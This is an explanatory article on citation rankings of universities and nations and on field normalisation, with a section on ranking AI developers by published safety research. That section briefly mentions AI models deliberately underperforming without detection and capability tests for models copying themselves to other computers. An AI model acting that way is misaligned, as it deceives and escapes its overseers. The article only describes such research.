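# Citation rankings of institutions and nations, and the ranking of AI developers by published safety research

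## What do citation rankings measure, and how could AI developers be ranked in the same way?

A citation ranking orders universities, other research organisations or countries by how often later publications cite their work. The methods come from scientometrics, the quantitative study of scientific publishing, and scientometricians have disagreed for decades about how much these rankings are worth. More recently, outside groups have begun to compare the companies that build large AI models in a similar way, by counting the research they publish on making those models safe.

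### Citations and the databases that hold them

A paper gains one citation each time a later publication lists it among its sources. In *Caveats for the Use of Citation Indicators in Research and Journal Evaluations*, Leydesdorff (2009) treats a citation count as a sign of how useful a paper has been to researchers elsewhere who are building new claims, but denies that it can show the work's intrinsic quality. Where and when a paper appears also matters, because journals already have settled patterns of citing one another.

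The counts come from citation databases, which store each publication's authors, addresses and reference list, and link the references to the cited papers. Borrego and Urbano (2025) recount the history of these databases in *OpenAlex*. Eugene Garfield started the first one, the Science Citation Index, in 1963 with 613 journals and 1.4 million citations. It grew into Web of Science, a subscription product that had almost no competition in research evaluation until 2004, when the publisher Elsevier launched Scopus and Google launched Google Scholar. OpenAlex, a free database from a nonprofit organisation, followed in 2022 and held 271.3 million works by November 2025.

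These databases differ in the literature they cover. Web of Science and Scopus index selected journals, books and conference proceedings. Google Scholar indexes whatever scholarly text it finds on the web, including theses, technical reports and preprints (papers that authors post online without waiting for peer review). Waltman (2015), in *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators*, reports that Scopus contained 97% of the 2005 publications in Web of Science, along with many that Web of Science lacked. Much computer science research appears in conference papers, but Web of Science has gaps in its coverage of important conferences, and work that appears both at a conference and in a journal can be counted twice. The share of works in English also differs, at about 75% in OpenAlex and 95% in Web of Science, according to an estimate cited in *Investigating Document Type, Language,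 Publication Year, and Author Count Discrepancies Between OpenAlex* (2025).

So a paper's citation count depends on the database. For one set of 16.8 million recent publications that all three databases index, Borrego and Urbano report 725 million references in Web of Science, 727 million in Scopus and 586 million in OpenAlex. The OpenAlex count is about a fifth lower, partly because OpenAlex drops references to documents it does not contain. Even so, CWTS (2026), the Leiden University centre that produces the widely used Leiden Ranking of universities, announced in July that it would stop using Web of Science. From 2027 its ranking will use only OpenAlex, for the sake of open data.

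Databases also sort publications into fields, which are areas of research, such as genetics or mathematics, with their own journals and habits of publishing and citing. Web of Science sorts publications by journal. Its staff place each journal in a subject category based on evidence that includes the journal's title and citation patterns.

### From papers to institutions

To rank universities, an analyst has to decide which papers belong to which university, using the address that each author gives on the paper. *The Leiden Ranking 2011/2012* (Waltman, Calero-Medina and colleagues, 2012) describes doing this in two rounds. The researchers first searched the address lists for each university's name, including variants and abbreviations ("TUM" for the Technische Universität München), and for well-known institutes whose papers may omit the parent university, such as Copenhagen's Niels Bohr Institute.

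Then they turned to academic hospitals, where many medical researchers work for a university but give only the hospital's address. They credited a hospital paper to a university if at least one author had named that university in half or more of their papers. They expected to have missed more papers than they wrongly added, and estimated that no more than 5% were missing for most universities.

Some of these decisions are conventions that could have been made differently. CWTS's *Universities* (2025), a methods page for the OpenAlex edition of the ranking, treats Oxford and Cambridge as single universities but splits the University of London into its colleges. A paper from Massachusetts General Hospital, a Harvard teaching hospital, counts for Harvard only if an author also names Harvard. Automatic matching adds errors. In a check cited by Borrego and Urbano, OpenAlex found 93% of the papers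 from the French engineering school École des Ponts, but 24% of the papers it returned under the school's name belonged to other institutions.

When several organisations write a paper together, an attribution rule determines how much credit each one gets. Full counting gives every university on the paper credit for a whole paper. Fractional counting divides the credit for one paper among them, so a university with two of the five addresses listed gets 0.4 of a paper. Waltman and colleagues prefer fractional counting for comparing universities because full counting counts the same paper several times.

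### Paper counts, total citations and citation rate

After deciding which papers belong to whom, an analyst can compute at least three numbers, and the ranking depends on which one they use. In Waltman's example, a research group has published five papers, which have received 14, 12, 3, 1 and 0 citations. Its paper count is 5, its total citations are 30, and its citation rate, the average number of citations per paper, is 30 / 5 = 6.

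Suppose the group publishes a sixth paper and nobody cites it. The paper count rises to 6, the total stays at 30, and the citation rate falls to 5. Paper counts and total citations never fall as an institution publishes more, so they favour large institutions. The 500 universities in the 2011/2012 Leiden Ranking had each published between about 3,200 and 61,600 papers in five years. The citation rate adjusts for size, but publishing a little-cited paper lowers it. A few highly cited papers can also raise it considerably. In Waltman's example, two of the five papers account for 26 of the 30 citations, and real citation data are usually lopsided in the same way.

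Waltman and colleagues took papers from 2005 to 2009 and counted citations up to the end of 2010, so the oldest papers had several more years to collect citations than the newest. They excluded citations that authors made to their own work. None of the three numbers measures productivity in the ordinary sense, because none accounts for how many researchers or how much money an institution had. Waltman and colleagues wanted to include such inputs but found no internationally comparable data.

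The Leiden Ranking now shows both figures that depend on a university's size and figures that do not, and readers choose which to use. CWTS (2026) released the latest edition on 4 November, covering 3,049 universities in 122 countries and territories.

Waltman and colleagues name three main groups that use university rankings. Governments, funding agencies and the media use them to follow the global competition between universities. University managers use them for marketing and to support decisions. Students and their parents use them to choose where to study. A citation ranking serves students and parents poorly because it measures research, which is not necessarily a good guide to a university's teaching. Waltman and colleagues acknowledge this about their own ranking.

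### AI developers and their safety research

An AI developer is a company that trains and releases large general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Few developers are at the front of the industry. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly report card from a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, covers nine: Alibaba Cloud, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai. The institute chose them mainly for their models' capability on a public leaderboard in April 2026 and their continued investment. It also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia.

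Most of what these companies do is not safety research, so counting their safety research requires a definition of it. The Future of Life Institute includes work that is "plausibly helpful for averting large-scale risks from misalignment or misuse", where misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. This covers interpretability research, which aims to explain why a model behaves as it does from its internal computations. It also covers research on scalable oversight, meaning ways for people to supervise models whose work they cannot easily check, and tests of whether a model has dangerous capabilities, such as being able to carry out cyberattacks or copy itself to other computers. The institute excludes research that mainly makes models more capable, papers on hallucination (when a model confidently states falsehoods), and model cards, the reports that developers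 issue with new models.

Other studies define safety research differently. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) looked for papers relevant to safe AI development from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. It found 80 and sorted them into nine approaches. A wider definition would include research on fairness and accountability, which has its own conferences. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of how AI research covers the risks of AI systems, includes those conferences for this reason. A developer strong in fairness research would benefit from the wider definition but get little or no credit under the institute's.

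Where safety research appears also complicates a ranking. According to *Whose Safety?*, most peer-reviewed technical safety research is published at the main conferences on machine learning and language processing, such as NeurIPS, ICML and ACL, so journals matter less here than in most sciences. But much safety research has not been peer reviewed. The reference list of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) includes conference papers, preprints on arXiv (the free online archive where AI researchers post most of their papers), and at least one post from Anthropic's alignment blog, on whether AI systems doing research could deliberately underperform without detection. Model cards also contain safety findings, including the results of dangerous-capability tests, but the Future of Life Institute does not count them as research.

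A developer's published safety output is all the papers and other research products on AI safety that it makes public. Besides papers, the institute's list allows for model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), software tools, code and data, though developers nearly always release these as part of a paper.

Ordinary citation rankings would miss some of this output. The Leiden Ranking's OpenAlex edition includes only articles, reviews and book chapters published in journals, books, book series or conference proceedings. Each must also have at least one reference and one author with a recorded affiliation. These rules exclude blog posts and any preprint that never reaches a conference or journal. Anyone ranking developers by their safety research therefore probably has to compile the list of publications separately. The Future of Life Institute did roughly this when it took over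 a collection that Zach Stein-Perlman had built for AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks developers' safety practices, and extended it to more companies and to the end of May 2026.

### Two ways to rank developers

One way to rank AI developers on safety is by their published safety research, using the number of papers, the number of citations, or the average citations per paper. This closely resembles a university ranking. The Future of Life Institute's version counts papers but not citations.

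The other approach is to rank developers by how their models score on safety benchmarks. A safety benchmark is a fixed set of tests that scores a model's behaviour on safety-related tasks, such as whether it refuses to help with a crime. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, runs a public table of this kind. According to its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, CAIS runs the tests itself and ranks models by their average score over six tests for high-risk behaviour. The ranking does not take the developer's research papers into account. The nearest equivalent for universities would be to rank them by their graduates' scores on an exam.

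Publication rankings and benchmark rankings are easy to confuse, partly because the same publication can contain both. The Future of Life Institute's index has 37 indicators in six domains. One indicator, in the "Existential Safety" domain, tracks published technical research, while four under "Current Harms" report benchmark results. A panel of seven experts grades the companies in each domain, and each expert can choose how to weight the indicators. The overall grade is an average over the domains. The index is therefore neither a publication ranking nor a benchmark ranking.

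There is no strong reason to expect a company's record of published safety research to match the safety of its models. A company can publish a great deal about the weaknesses of AI models and still release a model that has them. It can also publish nothing and train its model with methods from other people's papers. The evidence on Alibaba Cloud diverges widely, since the index credits it with stronger-than-expected benchmark performance but gives it an F for Existential Safety. That grade also reflects the lack of any public strategy for extreme risks.

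The more a ranking of AI developers resembles a university ranking, the more it shares that ranking's problems. Leydesdorff objects that universities and nations combine fields with different citing habits, so their mix of fields can determine their scores. Scientometricians have responded by adjusting for field. AI developers also do a mix of work, including interpretability, oversight and capability testing, but it is an open question whether the objection applies to them as strongly.

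It may also overlook selective publication, which matters more for companies. Waltman and colleagues counted it a strength of the Leiden Ranking that it uses no data supplied by universities, which could manipulate it. An analyst can likewise collect a developer's papers without the developer's help, but the developer has already chosen which research to release. The Future of Life Institute warns that "companies control what they disclose", which makes it hard to tell a secretive company from a careless one, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the leading developers are disclosing less. If two companies do the same amount of safety research and one keeps half of it private, a count of papers will put the more open company well ahead, and adjusting for field would not correct that.

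## Why might a university or a nation be the wrong thing to compare by citations?

Mathematicians and geneticists publish and cite very differently, and most universities employ both. Leydesdorff objects to citation rankings for this reason. He starts with journals, where the differences are easiest to see, then moves on to universities and nations.

### From journals to universities

The usual citation measure for a journal is its impact factor, which is the number of citations made in one year to items the journal published in the previous two years, divided by the number of those items. Leydesdorff plotted the 2005 impact factors of 181 mathematics journals and 119 genetics journals, and the averages differed roughly tenfold.

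Geneticists can be cited more than mathematicians without doing better work, because citation habits differ between fields. Every citation a paper receives comes from another paper's reference list, so fields with short reference lists produce fewer citations per paper. Leydesdorff and Shin (2010), in *How to evaluate universities in terms of their relative citation impacts*, contrast a paper with six references, as a mathematician might write, with one that has 40. Mathematicians also cite older work, so a two-year window misses more of their citations. Eugene Garfield, who developed the impact factor, later admitted that he chose two years partly because it suited biochemistry and molecular biology.

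Leydesdorff concludes that nobody should compare disciplines by their citation rates, or divide research money among disciplines on that basis.

Even within one field, papers of different types collect citations at different speeds. Leydesdorff compared journals with "Letters" in their titles (letters are short reports of new results) with review journals and all the rest. The cited half-life, which is the median age of a journal's articles that were cited in a given year, was on average less than half as long for letters journals as for the others. Counting citations over a short period therefore favours people who write letters, while a long period favours people who write reviews, so changing the number of years could reverse the ranking of two groups in the same specialty. Review journals still had much the highest impact factors, averaging 4.0 against 1.8 for letters journals and 1.5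 for the rest.

A university contains many fields and produces every type of paper. Leydesdorff observes that, going by the figures, a university that wants a higher place in a national ranking by citation rate should close its mathematics department. He takes this absurd advice as a sign that institutions are the wrong units for such comparisons, because they are "intellectually heterogeneous". An institution or nation is intellectually heterogeneous when it works in many fields with different publishing and citing habits. Leydesdorff does not consider this a defect, since institutions exist partly to bring different perspectives together.

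He credits the point to a 1985 article by the sociologist Harry Collins. Leydesdorff and Zhou (2009) quote the passage in *Are the contributions of China and Korea upsetting the world system*, and the wording there is different. Collins complains of "non-cognitive boundaries". He was criticizing John Irvine and Ben Martin, who had evaluated research by comparing units such as laboratories, departments and nations. Scientists who work on the same problem read and answer one another across these boundaries. Collins therefore thought that a science policy with intellectual goals should start from research areas, wherever the people in them work.

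Martin and Irvine replied that evaluators should compare "like with like", for example astronomy departments in France with those in Britain. Leydesdorff and Zhou accept that this can show each group's contribution to astronomy worldwide, but say it cannot show how the departments have developed within their own countries.

Collins's claim is broader than the one about mathematics departments. He asks what a science policy should be about, which no calculation can settle, whereas Leydesdorff's claim is largely arithmetical and can be checked.

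### Closing the mathematics department

Suppose that a university publishes 100 papers in genetics, which receive 20 citations each on average, and 100 in mathematics, which receive 2 each. Suppose also that 20 and 2 are the world averages for those fields, so that the university is exactly average in both. Its citation rate is

(100 × 20 + 100 × 2) / 200 = 11.

If the university closes its mathematics department, its citation rate nearly doubles to 2,000 / 100 = 20, even though its geneticists' papers have not improved.

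This is a composition effect, a difference in overall scores that comes from the mix of fields and not from performance within any field. If *s* is the share of the university's papers in genetics, its citation rate is 2 + 18*s*. Shifting ten percentage points of its papers from mathematics to genetics adds 1.8 citations per paper.

Even with better mathematicians, the university could raise its citation rate by closing the department. If the mathematicians' papers received 4 citations each, twice the world average, the university's rate would be 12, and closure would raise it to 20. Their papers would need to average at least 20 citations, ten times the world average, for closure not to raise the rate.

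The mix of fields can also reverse the order of two universities. Suppose one university's 100 genetics papers average 22 citations and its 100 mathematics papers average 4. It beats the world average in both fields, and its overall average is 13 citations per paper. A second university that publishes only genetics ranks higher with 15 citations per paper, even though that is a quarter below the world average for genetics.

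Closure helps only in a ranking by citation rate. The first university's total citations would fall from 2,200 to 2,000 and its paper count would halve, so it would drop in a ranking by either measure. The mix of fields still affects a ranking by total citations, though, because a university with a fixed number of posts could raise its total by hiring geneticists in place of mathematicians.

The numbers 20 and 2 are invented, but real gaps are also large. *The Scientific Impact Derived From the Disciplinary Profiles* (Allik, Lauk and Realo, 2020) lists citation rates by field for 107 countries and territories, for papers from 2009 to 2019. American papers averaged 6.5 citations in mathematics and 37.6 in molecular biology and genetics. This nearly sixfold gap is smaller than the one between the journals' impact factors, perhaps because mathematics papers collect citations slowly and eleven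 years gives them more time. At these rates, a university with equal numbers of papers in the two fields would raise its average from about 22 to 37.6 by closing its mathematics department.

### Evidence from Italian universities

These examples show that the mix of fields can determine a ranking, but not how often it does. Abramo and D'Angelo (2007), in *Measuring Science*, had unusually good data for measuring this, because the Italian research ministry assigns every academic to one scientific discipline. Science and engineering have 205 disciplines, grouped into nine broad areas, and 69 universities had staff in at least one of these disciplines. Abramo and D'Angelo matched the academics to their papers in the Science Citation Index for 2001 to 2003, using a name-matching algorithm and some manual work.

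They then checked whether the index covered enough of what the universities produced. In eight areas, indexed articles made up more than 90% of the work that universities submitted to a national research assessment for the same years. They dropped the ninth area, civil engineering and architecture, where the share was lower.

Their study measured papers per researcher rather than citation rates, so it extends the objection to rankings by output. Italy had almost the same number of academics in mathematics (3,108) as in chemistry (3,150), but the chemists published four times as many papers, at 1.31 per researcher per year against 0.33 for the mathematicians.

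The gaps within an area were often even wider. In industrial and information engineering, researchers in the most prolific discipline published 39 times as many papers each as those in the least prolific. In medicine, the ratio was 23. So sorting universities' work into broad areas such as "engineering" or "medicine" leaves most of the problem unsolved.

Abramo and D'Angelo ranked the universities twice within each area to see how this affects rankings. For the first ranking, they divided a university's papers in the area by its researchers there. For the second, they divided the university's papers per researcher in each discipline by the national average for that discipline, then averaged the results, weighting each discipline by the university's number of researchers in it. A score of 1 means that a university's researchers publish as much as the national average for their disciplines.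 The last three columns below show how far the second ranking differed from the first.

| Area | Papers per researcher per year | Most prolific discipline ÷ least prolific | Universities that changed rank | Largest move (places) | Median move (places) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.33 | 6 | 47 of 53 | 11 | 2 |
| Physics | 1.11 | 8 | 53 of 55 | 20 | 3 |
| Chemistry | 1.31 | 3 | 48 of 57 | 16 | 3 |
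| Earth sciences | 0.44 | 7 | 41 of 44 | 22 | 6 |
| Biology | 0.87 | 7 | 52 of 58 | 35 | 3.5 |
| Medicine | 0.75 | 23 | 44 of 52 | 44 | 3 |
| Agricultural and veterinary sciences | 0.34 | 20 | 33 of 34 | 21 | 4 |
| Industrial and information engineering | 0.46 | 39 | 44 of 50 | 30 | 4 |

In medicine, 44 of 52 universities changed rank, at least one of them by 44 places. Across all eight areas, about nine in ten did.

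That last figure overstates the problem. When one university falls 44 places, every university it passes moves up by one, so a few large errors can change nearly every university's rank. The median move was between two and six places. The uncorrected ranking was a fair approximation for most universities but badly wrong for a few, and a reader who saw only that ranking could not tell which few.

The case for the second ranking rests on the size of the gaps between disciplines, since a disagreement between two rankings does not prove that the second is right. It is hard to believe that engineers in one discipline are 39 times as productive as engineers in another in any sense that a funder should reward. When Abramo and D'Angelo also tried a more complex measure that accounted for citations and the number of co-authors, the largest and average changes in rank were even bigger.

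Robinson-Garcia, Torres-Salinas and colleagues (2019), in *Mining university rankings*, conclude that the disciplinary biases of citation data carry over even into rankings that also use Nobel prizes, staff numbers or surveys of reputation. They examined the scores of 356 universities in seven world rankings, including the Shanghai and Times Higher Education rankings, and found that a single underlying factor accounted for 83% of the variation. To identify that factor, they compared the scores with each university's h-index, the largest number *h* such that *h* of its papers have at least *h* citations each. The h-index correlated with all seven rankings, at between 0.75 and 0.96. They therefore take publications and citations to be the basis of all seven.

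### Nations

Leydesdorff treats a nation as a collection of institutions, so whatever holds for a university also holds for a country. He and others had in mind the ranking in "The scientific impact of nations", a 2004 *Nature* article by David King, then the British government's chief scientific adviser. King compared 31 countries by their papers and citations. He warned that citation analyses must not be used to compare disciplines, because medical papers receive many more citations than mathematical ones and would dominate a combined total. His main table nevertheless ranked countries by totals over all fields.

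Abramo and D'Angelo cite this as a case of a scientometrician who knows the danger and still cannot resist the ranking. They are a little hard on King, who also published a table of citations per paper adjusted for field and year. But he did not adjust the totals or the comparisons of output per researcher in this way, and mixing public and company researchers distorts the per-researcher figures further.

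Abramo and D'Angelo explain the danger with two imaginary countries that invest only in mathematics and chemistry. Country B invests half as much again as country A, but puts 70% of its money into mathematics, while A puts 70% into chemistry. Say that A has 100 researchers and B has 150, and that all of them publish at the Italian rates. Then the yearly output is

A: 70 × 1.31 + 30 × 0.33 ≈ 102 papers

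B: 45 × 1.31 + 105 × 0.33 ≈ 94 papers.

Country A publishes more papers than country B with two-thirds as many researchers. Its lead per researcher looks large, at 1.02 papers against 0.62, although chemists publish at the same rate in both countries, as do mathematicians. If each researcher's output is divided by the average for their field, everyone scores 1, and B's total is half as large again as A's. This correction assumes that an average year's work in mathematics is worth as much as an average year's work in chemistry. Someone who thinks a country needs chemistry more could reject that assumption, but they would be making a judgement about priorities that can't be derived from a count of papers.

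Policy advice can depend on such totals. In 2006 the economist Giovanni Dosi and two co-authors disputed the "European paradox", the idea that Europe leads in science but fails to turn it into innovation. They argued, largely from King's figures, that European science was itself weak, and recommended more support for frontier research and less emphasis on networking. Abramo and D'Angelo think that Dosi may well be right about the paradox, but that aggregate figures cannot show that he is.

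Totals can also hide how a country is doing in the technologies that matter most to its government. Kostoff, in *The Scientific Wealth of Nations*, objected that King's figures lumped critical technologies together with unimportant ones. China ranked ninth by total papers in 1997–2001, but according to Leydesdorff and Zhou's account of Kostoff's reply, it had recently overtaken the United States in nanotechnology.

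Times Higher Education's *Top 20 nations in output and world share* (2009) gives each nation's citations per paper for 2004 to 2008 relative to the world average. The Netherlands was 49% above the average and South Korea was 30% below. Times Higher Education told readers to treat these figures with caution because nations concentrate on different fields, and citation rates vary by field.

The mix of fields may explain some of that gap. Leydesdorff and Zhou looked at the same two countries using papers from 2002, when the Science Citation Index held 15,127 records with a South Korean address and 18,792 with a Dutch one. They mapped which of the roughly one hundred most common title words in each set occurred together. The Korean map was mostly natural science, with a separate cluster on Asian medicine, while the Dutch map centred on biomedicine and biotechnology.

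The fields in which Dutch research is concentrated have longer reference lists, so the Netherlands benefits from the composition effect. The database also covered these fields best. Leydesdorff makes the same point about East Asia, where research was less developed in the life sciences than in the United States and most of Western Europe, while the index was stronger in the life sciences than in the physical sciences. A country whose main fields are poorly covered has fewer of its papers in the index and also loses citations from journals outside it. Leydesdorff and Zhou conclude that part of the Dutch lead may come from the database, but they could not say how much, because the totals do not separate the effect of a country's mix of fields from the quality of its papers.

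Language adds to the mismatch. In Leydesdorff's count of about a million papers in the 2005 index, 98.7% were in English, 0.2% in Chinese and 0.1% in Japanese. Robinson-Garcia and Jimenez-Contreras (2017), in *Analyzing the disciplinary focus of universities*, report that Web of Science and Scopus both favour English and cover the social sciences, humanities and engineering poorly. Comparing countries one field at a time helps with the uneven coverage of fields, since everybody in a badly covered field should lose papers at about the same rate, but it does not help a country whose researchers publish in a language other than English. Leydesdorff's figures are about twenty years old, and the size of the effect may have changed a good deal since.

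In the database that Allik and colleagues used, Panama has the highest citation rate in the world. Its papers average 27.3 citations, against 23.5 for Switzerland and 19.6 for the United States. The database includes a country's papers in a field only if their total citations pass a threshold, and Panama missed it in 11 of the 22 fields, including mathematics, chemistry and physics. Leaving out a country's weaker fields can raise its average, just as closing departments would raise a university's. The mix of fields doesn't fully explain Panama's rate, though, because its papers in clinical medicine alone average 99.2 citations, five times the American figure.

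### Diffusion and quality

Leydesdorff argues that citations cannot show the quality of research, and this would hold even if every university worked in a single field. In his view, citations show how far a claim has spread through the network of researchers, and a good paper in a thinly connected part of that network has few people nearby to cite it. His example is the journal *Science and Public Policy*, which had an impact factor of about 0.3, the second-lowest of the 20 journals in its citation neighbourhood. Its betweenness centrality, which measures how often the shortest route between two other journals in the network runs through it, was nearly 70%. *Scientometrics* scored 4.4% in its own neighbourhood. *Science and Public Policy* therefore did a great deal to connect separate literatures, which its impact factor did not reflect.

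Citations also depend on timing. Leydesdorff and Zhou point out that a paper might have gone uncited if it had appeared earlier or later than it did. Correcting for field and year would account for some of this, but only for differences that affect a whole field alike. It would not help a researcher who works between fields, or one whose correct idea comes ten years too early.

How damaging this is depends on what the ranking is for. A funder can reasonably count citations, with suitable corrections, to learn whose work other researchers have taken up. Using those counts to judge whose work is best requires some further reason to think that better work is taken up more.

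### Does the argument rule out every comparison?

Taken literally, Leydesdorff's conclusion that institutions are the wrong units would end citation rankings of universities. But if a mixture of fields made comparison impossible, very little would be left to compare. He says himself that individual researchers may also be heterogeneous, since creative people tend to cross the boundaries between fields, and the Italian figures show large differences between disciplines inside a single area.

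The arithmetic supports a weaker conclusion, that citation rates can mislead when universities have different mixes of fields. Two universities with the same mix can be compared by citation rate without any composition effect, and the closure paradox disappears if each paper is judged against others from its own field. Scientometricians call this field normalisation, and it is their standard reply.

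Leydesdorff has made corrected comparisons himself. With Shin, he ranked seven South Korean universities by the citations that their papers from 2005 to 2007 received in 2009. They divided each citation by the number of references in the citing paper, so a citation from a paper with 40 references counted as 1/40. Before this correction, Korea University had 1.81 citations per paper and KAIST, a smaller university that specialises in science and technology, had 1.73, but KAIST was ahead afterwards.

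No other university changed places. The correction had little effect because the reference lists that cited the seven universities were of similar length, averaging between about 29 and 32 entries. Differences in mix limit the size of a composition effect, so the uncorrected order may be nearly right when the universities are alike.

Abramo and D'Angelo also object only to uncorrected comparisons. *The VQR, Italy's second national research assessment* (2018) states that any comparison of universities' productivity must begin with measurement in each field. Abramo and D'Angelo are more cautious about comparing nations. Countries have no common way of classifying their researchers by discipline, so the Italian method cannot be used. They would compare countries within the citation index's subject categories, without adding up the results.

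Another way to avoid the problem is to compare an institution or country with its own past. Leydesdorff and Zhou did this with King's figures, measuring how each country's share of world citations changed between 1993–1997 and 1997–2001. Share grew fastest in China, Singapore, South Korea, Iran and Portugal, a very different list from King's leaders. A country's mix of fields probably changes slowly enough for this comparison to be informative over a few years.

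This test can still mislead. The university that closes its mathematics department would appear to improve, from 11 citations per paper to 20. Changes in the database can also distort the results. *Evaluation of research and evolution of science indicators* (2009) describes the "decline of British science", a subject of intense political debate in the 1980s, as partly an artefact of methodological decisions about which journals to count.

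Collins's complaint still applies after all these corrections. The passage that Leydesdorff and Zhou quote lists the discipline, along with the laboratory and the nation, as a non-cognitive boundary, so sorting papers by discipline would not have satisfied him. He wanted to know how research areas were doing, which a university's average does not show, however carefully it is calculated.

Ranking universities separately in each field partly answers his objection. But Robinson-Garcia and Jimenez-Contreras point out that these rankings usually define a field by a set of journals, which need not match any department. A university's "economics" score may include papers from its business school and leave out some by its economists. An overall score is even less informative about any one field. A university whose corrected score equals the world average may be average in everything, or it may have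 excellent geneticists and poor mathematicians. Somebody choosing where to do a doctorate in mathematics would need to know which.

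## Does correcting for differences between fields make the rankings sound?

Field normalisation is the strongest reply to Leydesdorff's objection, because it corrects for the differences in citation rates behind the mathematics-department argument. An analyst divides each paper's citations by the average for all papers from the same field and year. If mathematics papers average 2 citations and genetics papers average 20, a mathematics paper with 4 citations and a genetics paper with 40 both score 2.

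In the earlier example, closing the mathematics department raised the university's citation rate even when its mathematicians were cited at twice the world average for their field and its geneticists only matched the average for theirs. After normalisation, the university's papers average 1.5, and closing the department would lower that score to 1.

The correction changes real rankings too. In the 2011/2012 Leiden Ranking, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Massachusetts Medical School came third and fourth by citations per paper, with 14.46 and 14.37. MIT's research leans towards the natural sciences and engineering, where papers collect fewer citations than in medicine. When Waltman and colleagues corrected for field, MIT came first, at 2.17 times the world average, and the medical school came 50th, at 1.40.

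Scientometricians generally agree that comparisons between universities need some correction of this kind. They have disagreed about how to carry it out.

### Two ways to average

Waltman, van Eck and colleagues (2010), in *Towards a new crown indicator*, set out the two main measures. Both start from *n* papers, where paper *i* has *cᵢ* citations and *eᵢ* expected citations. The older measure, CPP/FCSm (citations per publication over mean field citation score), divides total citations by total expected citations:

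CPP/FCSm = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) / (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ).

The newer one, the mean normalised citation score or MNCS, takes the ratio for each paper and then averages the ratios:

MNCS = (c₁/e₁ + c₂/e₂ + … + cₙ/eₙ) / n.

A score of 1 is the world average on both. Now take one mathematics paper with 2 expected citations and one genetics paper with 20, and give each of them 10 citations:

CPP/FCSm = (10 + 10) / (2 + 20) = 0.91

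MNCS = (10/2 + 10/20) / 2 = 2.75.

The same two papers are slightly below the world average by one measure and nearly three times the world average by the other.

The gap arises because the two indicators weight the papers differently. CPP/FCSm is also an average of the paper-by-paper ratios, but it weights each paper by its expected citations, so here the genetics paper counts ten times as much as the mathematics paper. MNCS weights them equally, so one extra citation to the mathematics paper adds 0.25 to the MNCS, while one to the genetics paper adds only 0.025.

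A paper in a rarely cited field can therefore dominate a score, as the mathematics paper does in the example by supplying 5 of the 5.5 points. If the field is also small, the expected figure is an average over few papers, so a handful of citations to any of them can shift the score of everyone in the field.

### The crown indicator dispute

CWTS, the Leiden centre, used CPP/FCSm for more than a decade and called it the "crown indicator". Opthof and Leydesdorff (2010), in *Caveats for the journal and field normalizations in the CWTS ("Leiden") evaluations*, argued that it was seriously flawed because "one divides averages instead of averaging divides". They wanted to calculate the ratio for each paper first and then average the ratios.

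Their main example was a professor of biomedical engineering at Amsterdam's Academic Medical Center, who published in both engineering journals with few citations and medical journals with many. For this professor's 65 articles, dividing the totals gave 0.71, well below the world average. Averaging the ratios gave 0.91, with a standard error of 0.11, which is statistically indistinguishable from the average. Two other scientists at the hospital had tied at 1.00 in the Leiden figures, and the new calculation separated them, at 1.50 and 0.93. (Opthof and Leydesdorff compared each paper with its journal's average, since they could not reproduce the field averages, but the two ways of averaging differ in the same manner.)

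Part of their case was that arithmetic requires division before addition. The Leiden group rightly replied in *Rivals for the crown* (van Raan, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2010) that this rule applies to reading a formula, not to choosing one. To find the average income of the European Union, for example, an economist should add up the countries' incomes and populations before dividing, because an unweighted average of the national figures would be wrong.

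The Leiden group also pointed out that Jonas Lundberg had already made the proposal in 2007. But they conceded the argument about weights. They saw no good reason for a genetics paper to count more than a mathematics paper after the correction, and said they would change the indicator.

*CWTS crown indicator measures citation impact of a research group's publication oeuvre* (Moed, 2010) defends the older measure, which Moed had helped to create. He argued that researchers often cite one or two well-known papers as "flags" for a group's whole programme, so it should not matter whether a group's 100 citations come from two papers with 50 each or ten papers with 10 each. That is reasonable for a research group with a coherent programme, but a university has no such programme, and Moed himself thought that a single index for a whole university made little sense. He preferred a figure for each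 field, where the two measures give the same result.

For a score that covers several fields, the Leiden group's own theoretical work makes a better case for the change than Opthof and Leydesdorff did. In one hypothetical example, a faculty has 100 chemistry papers and 100 physics papers, all cited at the world average of 5 citations in chemistry and 10 in physics. It can afford new equipment for one department. The equipment would raise the chemists' citations by 80%, from 500 to 900, or the physicists' by 60%, from 1,000 to 1,600. The faculty's CPP/FCSm would be higher if the physicists got the equipment (1.40 against 1.27), but its MNCS would be higher if the chemists did (1.40 against 1.30).

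CPP/FCSm can also reverse the order of two units when each adds a paper with the same actual and expected citations. Suppose one unit has one paper with 3 citations where 1 was expected, and another has one paper with 12 where 6 were expected. They score 3 and 2. If each then publishes an uncited paper with 2 expected citations, their scores become 1 and 1.5. With MNCS, the first unit stays ahead, at 1.5 to 1.

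In an empirical companion paper, Waltman, van Eck and colleagues (2010) calculated both measures and found a correlation of 0.98 for 365 universities, 0.99 for 58 countries, and only 0.85 for 158 Dutch chemistry groups. So the change of measure mattered for people like the Amsterdam professor, but it would have moved few universities very far in the rankings.

### Göttingen's famous paper

Equal weights have a drawback, which the Leiden group had foreseen. New papers have very low expected citations. Mathematics papers published in 1999 averaged only 0.2 citations by the end of 2000, so a paper with a single citation by then scored five times the average. One of the Dutch chemistry groups had 15 papers with 88 citations in total. A recent paper with 5 of those citations, where 0.45 were expected, accounted for about a quarter of the group's MNCS.

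Leaving out the newest papers helps with this, and at first it also seemed to correct the University of Göttingen's inflated score. In January 2008 George Sheldrick of Göttingen published a history of SHELX, a set of programs for working out crystal structures, and crystallographers who used the programs cited it. By the end of that year it had 3,489 citations. Göttingen's MNCS for 2001 to 2008 was 1.66 with all papers included and 1.10 without those less than a year old.

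By the end of 2010 the paper had more than 16,000 citations and was no longer new. Without it, Göttingen's MNCS in the 2011/2012 Leiden Ranking would have been 1.09 instead of 2.04, and its rank 219th instead of 2nd.

Normalising by field could not prevent this, because the paper was just as extraordinary by the standards of crystallography. It isn't an error in the data either, since Sheldrick's programs were plainly useful to many people. But the university published thousands of other papers in those years, and second place is a badly misleading description of them.

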